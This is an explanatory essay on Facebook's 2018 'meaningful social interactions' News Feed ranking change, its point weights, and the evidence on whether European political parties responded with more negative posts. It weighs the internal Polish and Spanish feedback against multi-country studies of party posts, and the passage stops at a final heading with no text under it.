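# How European political parties responded to Facebook's 2018 ranking change with more negative posts

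## What Facebook changed in 2018 and how it scored posts

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ordered posts in its News Feed, the personalised stream users see when they open the site. The new ranking favoured posts likely to draw comments, reactions and reshares, which the company counted under a measure called meaningful social interactions (MSI). Facebook presented the change as a way to bring friends and families closer together. Political parties in several European countries later told the company's researchers that the change had pushed them towards attacking their opponents.

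Most of what outsiders know about the scoring comes from the Facebook Papers, internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. There are more than 1,300 documents, according to *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, and reporters have published or described only some of them.

### How the News Feed chooses

A typical user has far more posts waiting than time to read them. Facebook (2014) reported that a person had an average of 1,500 candidate posts at each login, and that the News Feed displayed about 300 of them. The site once showed posts in chronological order but later began ranking them, and by 2018 few people inside the company doubted that choice. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published an employee's presentation from that May in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. The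 employee reported that wherever Facebook switched ranking off, there was an immediate fall in both use of the site and engagement, meaning users' visible actions on a post (liking, reacting, commenting or sharing).

Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, described the process in four parts. In Mosseri (2018), in *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, these are the inventory of available posts, the signals attached to each, a set of predictions and a final relevancy score. Facebook (2021) later filled in the engineering. The system gathers what a user's friends, groups and followed organisations have posted since the last visit, along with some older posts that the user has not yet seen. A lightweight model cuts this pile to about 500. Larger models then estimate, for each remaining post, the probability that this particular user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on, from signals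 such as the type of post and how often the user has interacted with its author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

Each Y is the predicted probability of one kind of action, each w is the weight Facebook gives that action, and V is the score that decides the post's place. A final pass adjusts the order slightly for variety, so that a user does not see several videos in a row. The score is specific to each post and viewer, so the same post can rank first in one person's feed and four-hundredth in another's. This account dates from three years after the change, but its outline matches Mosseri's. *Facebook Feed AI system*, which the company, now named Meta, updated in June 2026, still describes the same steps, with a chronological view for users who ask for it.

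A political party publishes through a Page, a public profile that users can follow. Following a Page only makes its posts eligible for the follower's feed, where they compete with posts from friends, family and other Pages. Sonderman's *Less than 8% of Facebook fans see your posts* reported that about 7.5% of a Page's fans saw a post from it on a given day, and only 2.8% for Pages with over a million fans. Those figures are old and come from an earlier algorithm, but parties continued to depend on Facebook's ranking to reach their supporters. Anna Sikora, who handles social media for the left-wing Polish party Razem, said in a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes that most of the party's own voters never see its milder posts.

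Facebook does not publish a post's reach, which is the number of people who are shown it. A party can buy reach through advertising, but spending on political advertisements is generally low in Europe. Without advertising, its posts need a high score to gain reach. Early responses help because the system includes likes from only minutes ago when it ranks a post for the next viewer.

### Two reasons for the change

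According to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018), Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told users on 11 January 2018 that his product teams would shift their goal from helping people find relevant content to encouraging meaningful interaction. Watching videos and reading news on Facebook was too often "just a passive experience", he wrote, and the company felt responsible for its users' well-being. He expected people to spend less time on the site and some measures of engagement to fall, but said the change would be good for the business in the long run.

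On the same day, Mosseri (2018) told Page owners in *Bringing People Closer Together* that posts from friends and family would take up more of the feed and public content less. Pages whose posts people generally didn't react to or comment on could lose the most, while Pages that prompted conversations between friends would lose less. Facebook would continue to demote "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting. Any party that read the notice knew to prompt more conversation, but not how much more, because Facebook didn't publish the ranking weights.

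Facebook had a second, internal reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and "original broadcast" posts, in which people share their own news, had been falling for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz, draws on internal memos recording fears that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. Mother Jones (2020) had reported, before Haugen's disclosures, that this was what really concerned executives. One data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they concluded that professionally produced material, especially video, was probably part of the problem.

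These motives are compatible. If professional video was crowding out ordinary people's posts, showing less of it could improve both users' well-being and the company's numbers, and an employee made both arguments in an internal training video. Facebook has stood by its public explanation, users' well-being. Its autumn 2021 memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, attributes the change largely to research showing that engagement with friends and family was better for people. But the way the company arrived at its weights suggests that the desire to improve its numbers considerably influenced the details.

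### The points

The News Feed team settled on MSI as its goal in November 2017 and had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes an internal note from that December explaining how the team chose the values. Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction, and many did not much value having their posts reshared. The team also ran experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes and others a few extra comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write in return. Comments therefore had a high value partly because they led people to post again, at a time when Facebook was short of original posts.

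In the first half of 2018, a like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction, such as "love", "haha" or "angry", was worth 5, as was a reshare without added text. Hagey and Horwitz also list a reply to an invitation at 5. A comment, message or reshare earned 30 if it was "significant", meaning that it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words) or, for messages and reshares, a photo or video. The two press accounts disagree about RSVPs to events, though the difference matters little for a party's daily posting. Hagey and Horwitz list a significant RSVP at 30 points, while Metz lists an RSVP at 15.

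Facebook then adjusted the total based on how the people involved were connected. It halved the total if they only belonged to the same group and multiplied it by 0.3 if they were strangers.

By adding up MSI across the site, staff could judge whether a change to the product had worked, and an undated internal Facebook document lists MSI among the company's "core growth metrics". To increase that total, the ranking used the predictions described above to raise posts that seemed likely to produce the most valuable interactions. A component called downstream MSI also raised a post if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it travelled down a chain of reshares.

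Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that from 2017 Facebook's ranking treated every emotional reaction as worth five likes, so "love" counted as much as "angry". During 2018, Facebook lowered the figure to four for all of them. Many people came away from the coverage of the Facebook Papers with the mistaken belief that Facebook had given anger a special bonus. Anger was the least used reaction, with 429 million clicks a week against 11 billion for "love", according to a document from 2020.

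The formula did not distinguish approval from hostility. A thoughtful reply and an insult of the same length each earned 30 points. In 2018, a BuzzFeed list about things white people say drew 16,000 comments, many from readers attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race, and the formula scored such arguments highly.

### An invented example

Suppose a party publishes one post setting out a policy and another attacking an opponent, and the same number of people see each. The figures in this example are made up.

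| Interaction | Points each | Policy post | Points | Attack post | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 400 | 400 | 150 | 150 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 20 | 100 | 150 | 750 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 10 | 300 | 60 | 1,800 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 200 |
| **Total** | | **440** | **850** | **400** | **2,900** |

The policy post got more interactions, 440 to 400, but the attack scored more than three times as many points. If 10,000 people saw each post, the attack earned 0.29 points per viewer and the policy post 0.085, so the algorithm would probably rank the attack higher for a follower whose habits match that average. Most of the attack's lead comes from comments. Even if reactions earned no points, the attack would still lead by 2,150 to 750.

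The result assumes that people respond to a policy post with a like and to an attack with a comment or an emoji. There is some evidence for part of this. The Shorenstein Center (2018), a media research institute at Harvard, cites a Pew Research Center study of press releases and Facebook posts by members of the US Congress. Posts expressing "indignant disagreement" got 50% more likes than bipartisan ones, three times as many comments and twice as many shares. If we apply those ratios to the policy post above and leave its 20 reactions unchanged, the indignant version gets 670 interactions and 1,700 points, about one and a half times the policy post's interactions and exactly twice its points. With these more realistic numbers, the attack leads even before weighting, and the point system widens its lead. However, American legislators before 2018 are an imperfect guide to European parties after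 it, and a bipartisan post is not quite the same as a policy post.

The example also assumes that every comment is long enough to count as significant, and it ignores the multipliers. The multipliers could matter a great deal to a party, since the people arguing under its posts often don't know each other. In the extreme case, where every interaction on the attack is between strangers and every interaction on the policy post keeps its full value, the attack's score falls from 2,900 points to 870, barely above the policy post's 850.

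### The first results

Facebook tested MSI at several strengths on a subset of users before the launch and kept testing it afterwards. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests run in August 2018, time spent on the platform had declined, as Zuckerberg had said it would. The fall in comments had slowed but not reversed, and the number of daily users had mostly improved, so the change was fairly successful on the company's own terms.

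It is unclear how the change affected the time people spent on Facebook. An internal note from November 2019, described by Metz, credits MSI with increases during 2018 in daily users, revenue and the time people spent looking at their News Feeds. This may be compatible with the finding that people spent less time on the platform as a whole, since they could still have spent longer in the feed, but the published accounts do not resolve the question. Zuckerberg's often-cited statement that Facebook had cut use by roughly 50 million hours a day, printed in full by Business Insider, concerned changes made in the last quarter of 2017, such as showing fewer viral videos, so that reduction cannot be a result of the January change.

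By April 2018, Facebook had found that relying on MSI was reducing daily use among Android owners in India. By the end of September, it had chosen 11 countries where it combined MSI with more video.

Publishers lost readers, as Mosseri had warned. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News and 46% at Breitbart compared with the previous six months, according to the data firm Comscore. The figures count website visits from all sources, so Facebook's part in the decline is unclear, and they don't directly measure the reach of party Pages.

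Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly over the summer of 2018, and many felt that the quality of their feeds had gone down. One internal memo showed that people found posts shared by close connections more trustworthy and meaningful than material from distant acquaintances. But Hagey and Horwitz report that the effects of the weight given to comments and reshares outweighed that benefit.

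## What parties told Facebook's researchers in 2019

In April 2019, fifteen months after the ranking change, two Facebook researchers wrote an internal report on how political parties had responded to it. A company team had travelled around the European Union to collect feedback from politicians and the people who ran their social media. Dominik Batorski, who co-founded the Polish analytics firm Sotrender and met the team in Warsaw, thought Facebook had been proactive in asking for opinions before the European Parliament elections that May.

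The published accounts do not list everyone the team met or the questions it asked. Two people who met the team described their conversations to the Washington Post, in the article carried by Stars and Stripes, and neither conversation seems to have been mainly about ranking. Batorski recalled that Facebook focused on the transparency of political advertising, while he raised concerns such as Pages that existed only for negative campaigning. Pawel Rybicki, who had worked on Andrzej Duda's 2015 presidential campaign, largely talked about how Facebook enforces its rules on what people may post. If Facebook's agenda was mostly advertising, the parties may have brought up the ranking change unprompted, which would make their complaints a little more persuasive, but two recollections from one city are not enough to show that this happened.

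### How the report became public

The report stayed inside Facebook for more than two years. Haugen secretly copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research before she left the company in May 2021, and Hagey and Horwitz published extracts from the report that September. Her lawyers also filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, alleging that Facebook had misled investors. One complaint, about MSI, drew on the parties' feedback.

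Haugen revealed her identity on 3 October in CBS News' television interview *Whistleblower*, in which the interviewer read out another extract. CBS News also published the complaints, which it had obtained from a congressional source, according to its *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. Two days later Haugen testified before the US Senate, and Hendrix (2021) shared a combined version of the filings in *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC*. The Post's article followed later in October and added the passages about Warsaw, using redacted copies that a group of news organisations had received. Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, told the paper it was "startling" that Facebook had never disclosed the politicians' complaints.

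Gizmodo's directory of the Facebook Papers, by Cameron and colleagues, lists a document called "Political Party Response to '18 Algorithmic Change", which is almost certainly the same report. But most public discussion relies on a few sentences that journalists and Haugen's lawyers chose. The lawyers were trying to show that Facebook had hidden bad news, and journalists tend to quote the most striking lines. If some parties liked the change or hardly noticed it, they could easily be missing from these accounts.

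### The general complaint

Parties told Facebook that the change had altered the nature of politics "for the worse", according to Just Security's *SEC Complaints*, a summary of Haugen's filings. They objected in particular to the emphasis on "reshareability", which they thought "systematically rewards provocative, low-quality content". Parties in the EU felt strongly that the change had "forced them to skew negative in their communications on Facebook". Many parties, including some that had become more negative, worried about the long-term effects on democracy.

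Nina Jankowicz, who studied social media and democracy in Central and Eastern Europe at the Wilson Center in Washington, had heard much the same from many parties in the region. They told her the change had made it harder to reach their supporters directly through their Pages. She thought this gave them an incentive to write posts that would draw comments and shares, often by tapping into anger, because those posts would still appear in people's feeds. Her account is independent of Facebook's researchers, but it also relies on what parties said.

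### Poland

The only figure in the published extracts comes from Poland. One party's social media team estimated that its posts had shifted from an even split between positive and negative to 80% negative. The researchers wrote that the party had done this "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". According to Just Security's summary, the party was trying to maintain its engagement.

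If the team kept publishing the same number of posts, the shift from 50% to 80% negative meant 30 more negative posts and 30 fewer positive ones in every 100. But the team could also have reached 80% without writing any more negative posts. If it used to publish 50 of each per month, for example, it could have cut its positive posts to about 12. It is also unclear whether the team counted ordinary opposition work, such as criticising a tax bill, as negative, or only attacks such as insulting the finance minister.

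Polish parties told Facebook that the change had made political debate on the platform nastier, and the report uses the phrase "social civil war" for the situation online. The Post attributes the phrase to the parties, but Polskie Radio's *Facebook fomented online 'social-civil war' in Poland* (2021), which relays an NBC News story by way of another Polish broadcaster, attributes it to a Facebook researcher who had talked to political operatives. Polskie Radio's headline overstates the evidence, since the researcher was passing on an assessment and had not measured what Facebook caused.

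The Post names Poland's two main parties, Law and Justice (in government since 2015) and the opposition Civic Platform. Both accused social media of deepening the country's political polarisation and called the situation "unsustainable". Agreement between such bitter rivals is striking, although blaming social media let each avoid blaming itself. They were criticising social media in general, not just one ranking change. The 80% estimate may have come from another party. Civic Platform's social media team did not say whether the report reflected feedback from anyone at the party, and Law and Justice officials declined interviews.

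### Spain

The researchers wrote that Spanish parties ran sophisticated operations to spread their posts as far and as fast as possible. These parties had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed they "try not to" make such attacks, but ultimately "you use what works".

This admission mostly concerns what worked in 2019. Harsh attacks may well have been the most engaging posts in 2017 too, and the published extracts contain no Spanish estimate of how much had changed. The Spanish evidence is therefore stronger support for the claim that parties respond to engagement than for the claim that the 2018 ranking change made them more negative.

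Hagey and Horwitz also cite Constella Intelligence, a digital risk protection firm that studied public Facebook pages about social and political debate in Spain. It found that insults and threats on those pages rose 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. That period includes the ranking change, but it begins with one of the most serious political crises in modern Spain, which would probably have made people angrier under any algorithm. The figure also covers public debate in general rather than posts by parties.

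### Radical parties and policy positions

Major mainstream parties in several European countries complained of a "structural incentive to engage in attack politics" and saw "a clear link" between this incentive and the outsize influence of radical parties on Facebook. Their radical rivals seem to have agreed about who was benefiting. According to Polskie Radio, a Facebook employee reported that extremist parties in various countries celebrated how the new algorithm rewarded their "provocation strategies" on subjects such as immigration. This agreement makes the complaint considerably more credible, because a party losing voters to a radical rival has a motive to blame the algorithm, while the parties that gained did not need an excuse.

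Haugen told a British parliamentary committee on 25 October 2021 that she knew of no research demonstrating a political bias on Facebook (UK Parliament, *Consideration of government’s draft Online Safety Bill*, 2021). She argued that ranking by engagement pushes people towards the extremes whether they start on the left or the right, and that "anger and hate is the easiest way to grow on Facebook". She also said that Facebook had never set out to favour divisive content.

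The researchers wrote that the turn to negative communication was leading parties "into more extreme policy positions", which is the most serious claim in the report and the one with the least detail behind it. Hagey and Horwitz attribute this to "some" European parties, which had shifted their positions to resonate more on the platform. In her CBS News interview, Haugen, paraphrasing a document that other people had written, gave a stronger version of what the parties meant: "You are forcing us to take positions that we don't like."

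None of these accounts identifies a party that changed a policy, or the policy it changed. This gap is important because a change of policy matters more than a change of tone. A party can stop insulting its opponents the day after an election, but a new position on immigration may bind it in government. Parties also had other reasons to change their policies. The arrival of large numbers of refugees in 2015 had already helped far-right parties across Europe, and mainstream parties might have hardened their positions in response even if Facebook had not changed its News Feed.

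The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India, but press accounts give no details, so it is hard to say how similar the complaints were. Also in April 2019, a Facebook data scientist who wanted to limit some reshares wrote that political operatives and publishers "rely more on negativity and sensationalism for distribution". He may have been repeating what the parties had told his colleagues. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, had emailed a Facebook official in autumn 2018, months before the report, to say that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". His complaint was more independent of the parties, though he had a commercial interest in the ranking.

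### What Polish party staff said in 2021

The Post's reporters interviewed several people in Polish politics for their October 2021 article. Anna Sikora of Razem, a small left-wing party that had not spoken to Facebook's team during its trip, described the same incentive. "Facebook wants blood," she said, explaining that a post reached lots of people if it quoted a stupid statement by an opponent. Her colleagues had also tried sharing more posts in groups and making short videos to find an audience, but with limited success.

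Tomasz Grabarczyk, who ran social media for the far-right Confederation, called Facebook's new ranking a "hate algorithm" but did not mind it. "I think we are good with emotional messages," he said. Confederation had 664,000 followers, more than any other Polish party, but only 11 seats in parliament. He thought Facebook was about 70% responsible for the party's entry into parliament. One of its posts demanded a border wall and showed a video of people trying to pull down barbed wire. It drew 1,900 likes and more than 1,000 comments.

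It is unclear from the article whether Grabarczyk had met Facebook's researchers. In any case, Confederation formed only in late 2018, so it had no earlier posting style to change. Its success is some evidence that provocative posts did well under the new ranking, but not that the ranking changed how a party behaved.

A consultant to Civic Platform's social media team, who spoke anonymously, remembered more extreme content gaining visibility in 2018. He thought Facebook gave far more exposure to a "bubble" that mainly spread anti-democratic statements. The article doesn't say whether he had met the researchers.

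Rybicki had met the researchers, but his recollections are a reason to be careful about how much to attribute to the 2018 ranking change. He compared Poland's 2015 presidential election to a war in which the parties had found a "new gun" in social media. Duda, the underdog, won with 51.5% of the vote. Other parties then had good reason to study his online campaign and campaign more aggressively on Facebook, years before MSI existed.

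These interviews took place two and a half years after the report and about a month after Hagey and Horwitz published extracts from it. The interviewees may have known what Facebook's researchers had written, and that could have influenced how they remembered 2018. Their accounts are still useful because the interviewees gave their own examples and disagreed about whether the algorithm was a problem.

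### How far to trust the 80% estimate

The estimate is one team's impression of its own posts. It reached the public through two researchers and then the press, without a count to support it. Since the party is anonymous, outsiders can't check the estimate against its Page. The team might have misremembered what it posted before 2018, especially if it already believed that Facebook had changed everything. The 80% figure also can't be treated as typical of Polish parties, because the published extracts give a figure for only one, and the researchers may have chosen it because it was dramatic.

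The party also had an interest in blaming Facebook. Doing so shifted responsibility for its attacks to the algorithm, and if Facebook could be persuaded to relax the ranking, the party's milder posts might reach more people. The timing makes the cause harder to identify, because Poland had both European and national parliamentary elections in 2019, and parties might have attacked each other more as the campaigns approached even without Facebook's change.

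On the other hand, the admission made the party look bad. Its team described its own attacks, when it could have sought sympathy by complaining about its opponents'. Exaggerating would also have been a little risky, because Facebook stored all the party's posts and knew how many people had seen each one, although there's no sign that Facebook checked. Parties in several countries gave similar accounts, and some of the parties that benefited agreed with those that complained.

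## Whether party posts became more negative

The parties' complaint conflates what parties post, how users respond, and what Facebook shows people. Each can change without the others. For example, a party might publish the same posts as before while its followers comment more on the hostile ones, or while Facebook shows the hostile ones to more people. Outsiders can measure posts and responses by reading a party's Page and counting the reactions, comments and shares, but they usually can't see how many people a post reached. Research on European parties therefore covers posts and responses, while research on local parties in the United States covers only responses. The best figures on what people saw are for American news articles.

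Only the first quantity can confirm that parties "skewed negative". The other two help to show whether they had a reason to.

### Poland

Batorski's firm Sotrender analysed posts by Poland's major parties for the article that Stars and Stripes carried. The firm found that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. This supports what the parties said about their incentives.

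The posts fit the complaint less well. Civic Platform turned more negative in 2015, the year it lost power and more than two years before the ranking change. Law and Justice became more positive on its main page after 2018. Going into opposition could by itself explain Civic Platform's turn. *Patterns of Negative Campaigning during the 2019 European Election* (Baranowski, Kruschinski and colleagues, 2022) found that, across 12 countries, 22% of opposition parties' posts were negative, compared with 11% of governing parties' posts. Law and Justice's change is harder to explain this way, because the party had already been in government for more than two years when its page became more positive.

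Neither history resembles the anonymous party's shift to 80% negative posts. But the Post reported Batorski's conclusions without percentages, so Civic Platform's posts may have become more negative again after 2018.

Sotrender also counted only official pages, and much of the parties' online fighting happened elsewhere. Batorski said that the rhetoric against LGBT "ideology" during Law and Justice's recent campaigns did not appear on its main account. If a party moved its attacks to pages run by sympathisers, its official page would look friendlier even if its campaign as a whole became more negative.

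Another analysis found that the 14 most popular posts by Polish parties during one week in 2020 all came from Confederation. Dani Lever, a Facebook spokeswoman, objected that reactions and comments don't accurately show what people see. She was right, and her objection applies to nearly all research on party posts.

### Twelve countries in 2014 and 2019

The broadest comparison over time covers 14,293 posts by parties in 11 EU countries and the United Kingdom. Three communication researchers compared 6,100 posts from the two weeks before the 2014 European Parliament election with 8,193 from the same period before the 2019 election. Thirteen trained coders marked what each post contained. Sotrender collected the data, so the study is not fully independent of the Polish analysis.

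Negative campaigning, which the researchers defined as disapproval, criticism or attacks aimed at political opponents, rose from 5% of posts to 7%. The share of posts that sought to evoke negative emotions such as fear and anger rose from 4.7% to 8%. Exaggerated or sensational posts rose from 4.7% to 6%, and populist ones from 4% to 6%. On this evidence, parties became more negative, but more than nine in ten posts contained no negative campaigning.

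The format of the posts changed much more than their tone. Videos rose from 13% of posts to 42%, while links fell from 33% to 17%. Parties were clearly willing to change what they published on Facebook, but we can't tell from these figures why they did.

The researchers also estimated how users responded, allowing for differences such as country, number of followers and type of post. In 2019, posts with attacks got about 26% more shares and 29% more comments (coefficients of 0.234 and 0.258 on a log scale). In 2014, they found no statistically significant difference. These results do not establish that the ranking change created the reward for attacking, because there may have been a reward in 2014 that the analysis did not detect.

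Other evidence suggests that people already tended to comment on and share negative posts before 2018. *Unleash Britain's Potential (To Go Negative)* (Rossini, Southern and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier studies of Austria's 2013 election and Hungary's 2014 election. In both countries, negative posts drew more comments and shares, but negativity had little or no effect on likes. In the 12-country data, negative emotion and sensationalism were associated with about as much extra sharing in 2014 as in 2019. The weight MSI gave to comments would have made this tendency more useful to parties.

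Conservative parties shifted most towards negative posts. In 2014 their posts were about as negative as those of centrist parties, but by 2019 their odds of attacking an opponent were almost four times as high as the centrists', and their odds of evoking negative emotions were more than three times as high. Nationalist parties were still more negative than centrists in 2019, but by a smaller margin than in 2014. This pattern fits the mainstream parties' complaint fairly well, since they had said they were being drawn into a style of politics that radical parties already practised. However, the researchers classed Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, as conservative while acknowledging that it could have counted as nationalist, so some of the conservative shift may come from a party that many people would call radical.

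Nationalist posts also attracted unusually high engagement in both years. Radical parties were already doing well on Facebook in 2014, before the ranking change could have affected them.

### Why the figures are so far below 80%

A rise from 5% to 7% seems far from the Polish team's estimate. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of negativity. The coders counted a post as negative campaigning only if it criticised a political opponent, so a gloomy post about hospital waiting times would not have counted. Baranowski and colleagues studied the same 2019 election, in ten of the same countries, and got 18%. They included negative statements about other targets, such as the EU, journalists or refugees, and they sampled a month of posts from parties that had won at least 5% of the vote.

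Baranowski and colleagues also classed 47% of posts as neutral, 26% as positive and 9% as balanced, whereas the Polish team seems to have divided its posts into only positive and negative. If we drop the neutral and balanced posts from Baranowski and colleagues' data, about 42% of the rest were negative, and half were negative for opposition parties. Counted this way, the average opposition party in 2019 had the same share of negative posts as the Polish party said it had started with. Moving to 80% would still be a big change, but it no longer looks impossible.

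A small average rise could mean that a few parties changed dramatically or that many changed slightly. Suppose 116 parties, the number in the 2019 sample, all post equally often. If seven of them went from 50% to 80% negative and the others stayed the same, the overall share would rise by 1.8 percentage points, about as much as the researchers found. Baranowski and colleagues coded only 142 Polish posts, too few to tell whether any one party was close to 80%.

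Attacks became less common as polling day approached, so samples from the last two weeks of a campaign probably understate how negative parties are. A more serious problem is that the 12-country comparison has no data between 2014 and 2019, so the whole increase could have happened by the end of 2017, before Facebook changed its ranking.

### Britain, and campaigns beyond Facebook

Britain's general elections in June 2017 and December 2019 allow a comparison over a shorter period. Rossini and colleagues collected 3,560 Facebook posts by eight parties and their leaders from the two campaigns. They identified attacks with a computer model trained on posts that two assistants had labelled. The share of posts containing an attack rose from 26.5% in 2017 to 35.4% in 2019. Some parties posted far more in one campaign than in the other, which could distort a simple comparison. After the researchers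 adjusted for party, type of account and week of the campaign, the odds of a post containing an attack were still 47% higher in 2019.

This is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of European parties' posts, and the result is in the direction the parties described. But the British Parliament spent much of those two and a half years deadlocked over Brexit, and Rossini and colleagues mainly attribute the rise to the resulting polarisation. They also suggest that parties may have been trying to exploit algorithms that favour outrage, though they did not test this.

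Posts that only attacked an opponent received about 1,000 more shares and 290 more comments than posts without an attack. Posts that mixed an attack with praise for the party's own side did not receive significantly more of either. A party trying to maximise shares and comments would therefore do better to leave out the praise. The researchers pooled the two elections, so the analysis can't show whether the advantage grew after 2017.

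They also found that the odds of an attack were nearly twice as high on a party's page as on its leader's. Parties may have been protecting their leaders from a backlash. As in Poland, how negative a party appears depends partly on which pages one reads.

*Attacking Each Other, Attacking Europe* (Holtz-Bacha and Johansson, 2022) found that 14% of campaign messages in the 2019 European election were negative, a lower share than in 2014. This figure covers all campaign messages, so it does not directly contradict the rise in negative Facebook posts. If campaigning in general became milder while Facebook posts became harsher, that would be weak evidence for a cause specific to Facebook. I would not put much weight on the comparison, because the studies used different samples and definitions.

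### Studies that use the timing of the change

A sudden jump at the time of the ranking change would be better evidence than a difference between two elections. In *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022) looked for such a jump in engagement with more than a thousand local party pages in the United States. They used a changepoint model, which estimates the date when the pattern in a series of numbers changes.

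The change they found was large. Kissell, in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, reports the number of shares in the first half of each year:

| Local parties | January–June 2018 | January–June 2019 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 150,862 | 1,684,586 | 11.2 times |
| Democratic | 222,297 | 800,659 | 3.6 times |

Democratic parties posted more often than Republican parties in the first half of 2019, so the Republicans' lead did not come from posting more. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, there was no similar rise on Twitter, so a general surge of enthusiasm for Republicans is a less likely explanation.

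However, the break came in the autumn of 2018, many months after the January announcement. Democrats were still ahead in the first half of the year, when the new ranking was already in use. A later adjustment to the formula or something connected with the November midterm elections might have caused the break. Reuning said the team could not establish the cause without access to the algorithm. The researchers measured responses and did not test whether Republican posts had become more negative, so their work is better evidence that Facebook can quickly change how much response a party gets than that parties changed their tone.

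Shaw's *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* used better data. Facebook's parent company gave accredited researchers counts of how often a link appeared in News Feeds and how often people shared it, broken down by users' political leaning. Shaw studied 811,104 articles from 35 American news outlets between January 2017 and January 2019.

Shaw first estimated homophily, meaning here how much more strongly the network connected people with similar politics than people with different politics. The data sort users into five groups, from very left-wing to very right-wing. Shaw measured how well one group's shares of an article predicted each group's views of it in the following month. The delay matters because people can only share what they have seen, so within a single month views also cause shares. If a group's shares mostly reach people close to it politically, homophily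 is high. Homophily rose sharply in January 2018 and stayed higher. Shaw describes the increase as a rough doubling, but the estimates are in logarithms and imply that homophily became 2.4 to 3.5 times as high.

The date of the update then served as an instrument, an outside event assumed to affect the outcome only by changing homophily. On that assumption, each 1% increase in homophily made the average shared article 0.05% more divisive. People's tendency to favour their own side when sharing articles they had seen also rose by 0.46%. Engagement rose by about a fifth for the less reliable outlets, excluding three very unreliable ones, and fell by about a fifth for the more reliable outlets. Website visits and Google searches for the same outlets showed no such split, so the cause was probably something on Facebook.

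The assumption behind the instrument is doubtful, because the 2018 change also raised the value of comments and reduced the number of posts directly from publishers, and either could have affected what people shared. This matters little for the parties' complaint, since these were all parts of the same ranking change. A separate update favouring trusted news sources, introduced at the same time, is more of a problem. Shaw allowed for it in the analysis of reliability, where it would have worked against the result.

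The effect on divisiveness was small. Tripling homophily would make the average shared article only about 6% more divisive. Shaw had a language model rate a sample of headlines and trained a second model to score the rest, so the measure is rough, and errors of this kind tend to make an effect look smaller than it is. The result is still some of the best evidence that the ranking change rewarded divisive material, as the parties said. But Shaw did not study whether news outlets changed their articles in response, and parties have different aims from newspapers.

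### Other possible causes

Several other events between 2014 and 2019 could have made party posts more negative. The arrival of refugees in 2015 gave parties a subject that lends itself to fear and anger. This may explain part of the 12-country result, in which negative emotion rose more than attacks on opponents did. The Catalan crisis was another such event, but it can't explain a trend across Europe.

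New radical parties could have raised average negativity without any existing party changing its behaviour. Baranowski and colleagues found that parties new to the European Parliament posted more negative than positive messages in 2019. But if newcomers were the main cause, we would expect the largest increase in negativity among nationalist parties, and it occurred among conservatives. Competition from radical rivals could still have pushed conservatives towards harsher messages, since populist, Eurosceptic and far-right parties grew from 42 seats to 73 between the two elections.

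Facebook also added reactions such as "angry" to the like button in 2016, giving people a quick way to respond to a post they found outrageous. Even before MSI existed, parties could have learned from these reactions that anger was popular. The new reactions also make engagement figures for 2014 and 2019 harder to compare, although shares and comments kept the same meaning.

British parties attacked more in the 2019 election than in 2017. The arrival of the refugee crisis and the reaction buttons can't easily explain this increase, because both came before the 2017 election. Brexit and the ranking change are among the remaining possible explanations, and two elections are not enough to separate them. A much better test would compare the same parties' Facebook posts and tweets month by month through 2017 and 2018. If the ranking change was responsible, their Facebook posts should have become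 more negative during 2018 while their tweets changed less.

My best guess is that the change strengthened an existing trend, making some parties more negative than they would otherwise have been. There is better evidence that the change altered parties' incentives than that it altered their posts, and none of these studies confirms a shift as large as the Polish one.

### Facebook's reply

A Facebook spokesperson rejected the suggestion that its ranking was to blame for political division, saying in a statement, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No" (Fox Business, *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). Clegg (2021), then the company's vice president of global affairs, accused the Wall Street Journal of "deliberate mischaracterizations" in its wider series on Facebook in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*.

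In its autumn 2021 memo to staff, Facebook argued that polarisation in the United States had been growing for decades before social media, and that it had fallen in several countries where many people use social media. The company added that polarising material also circulates on messaging apps that have no ranking. It conceded that showing more posts from friends and family meant showing more from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views.

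These are reasonable arguments against Facebook being the main cause of polarisation, but polarisation concerns how citizens feel about each other, and the parties were talking about their own posts. A party could double its attacks in response to the algorithm without making voters more hostile, especially if most of the people who saw the attacks already agreed with them. A country could even become less polarised while its parties' Facebook pages became nastier.

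Facebook had the data to answer the parties' complaint, but its replies to the press and to its staff included no figures on what parties posted or how far those posts spread.

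## Why parties adapt to a ranking rule, and what changing the rule does

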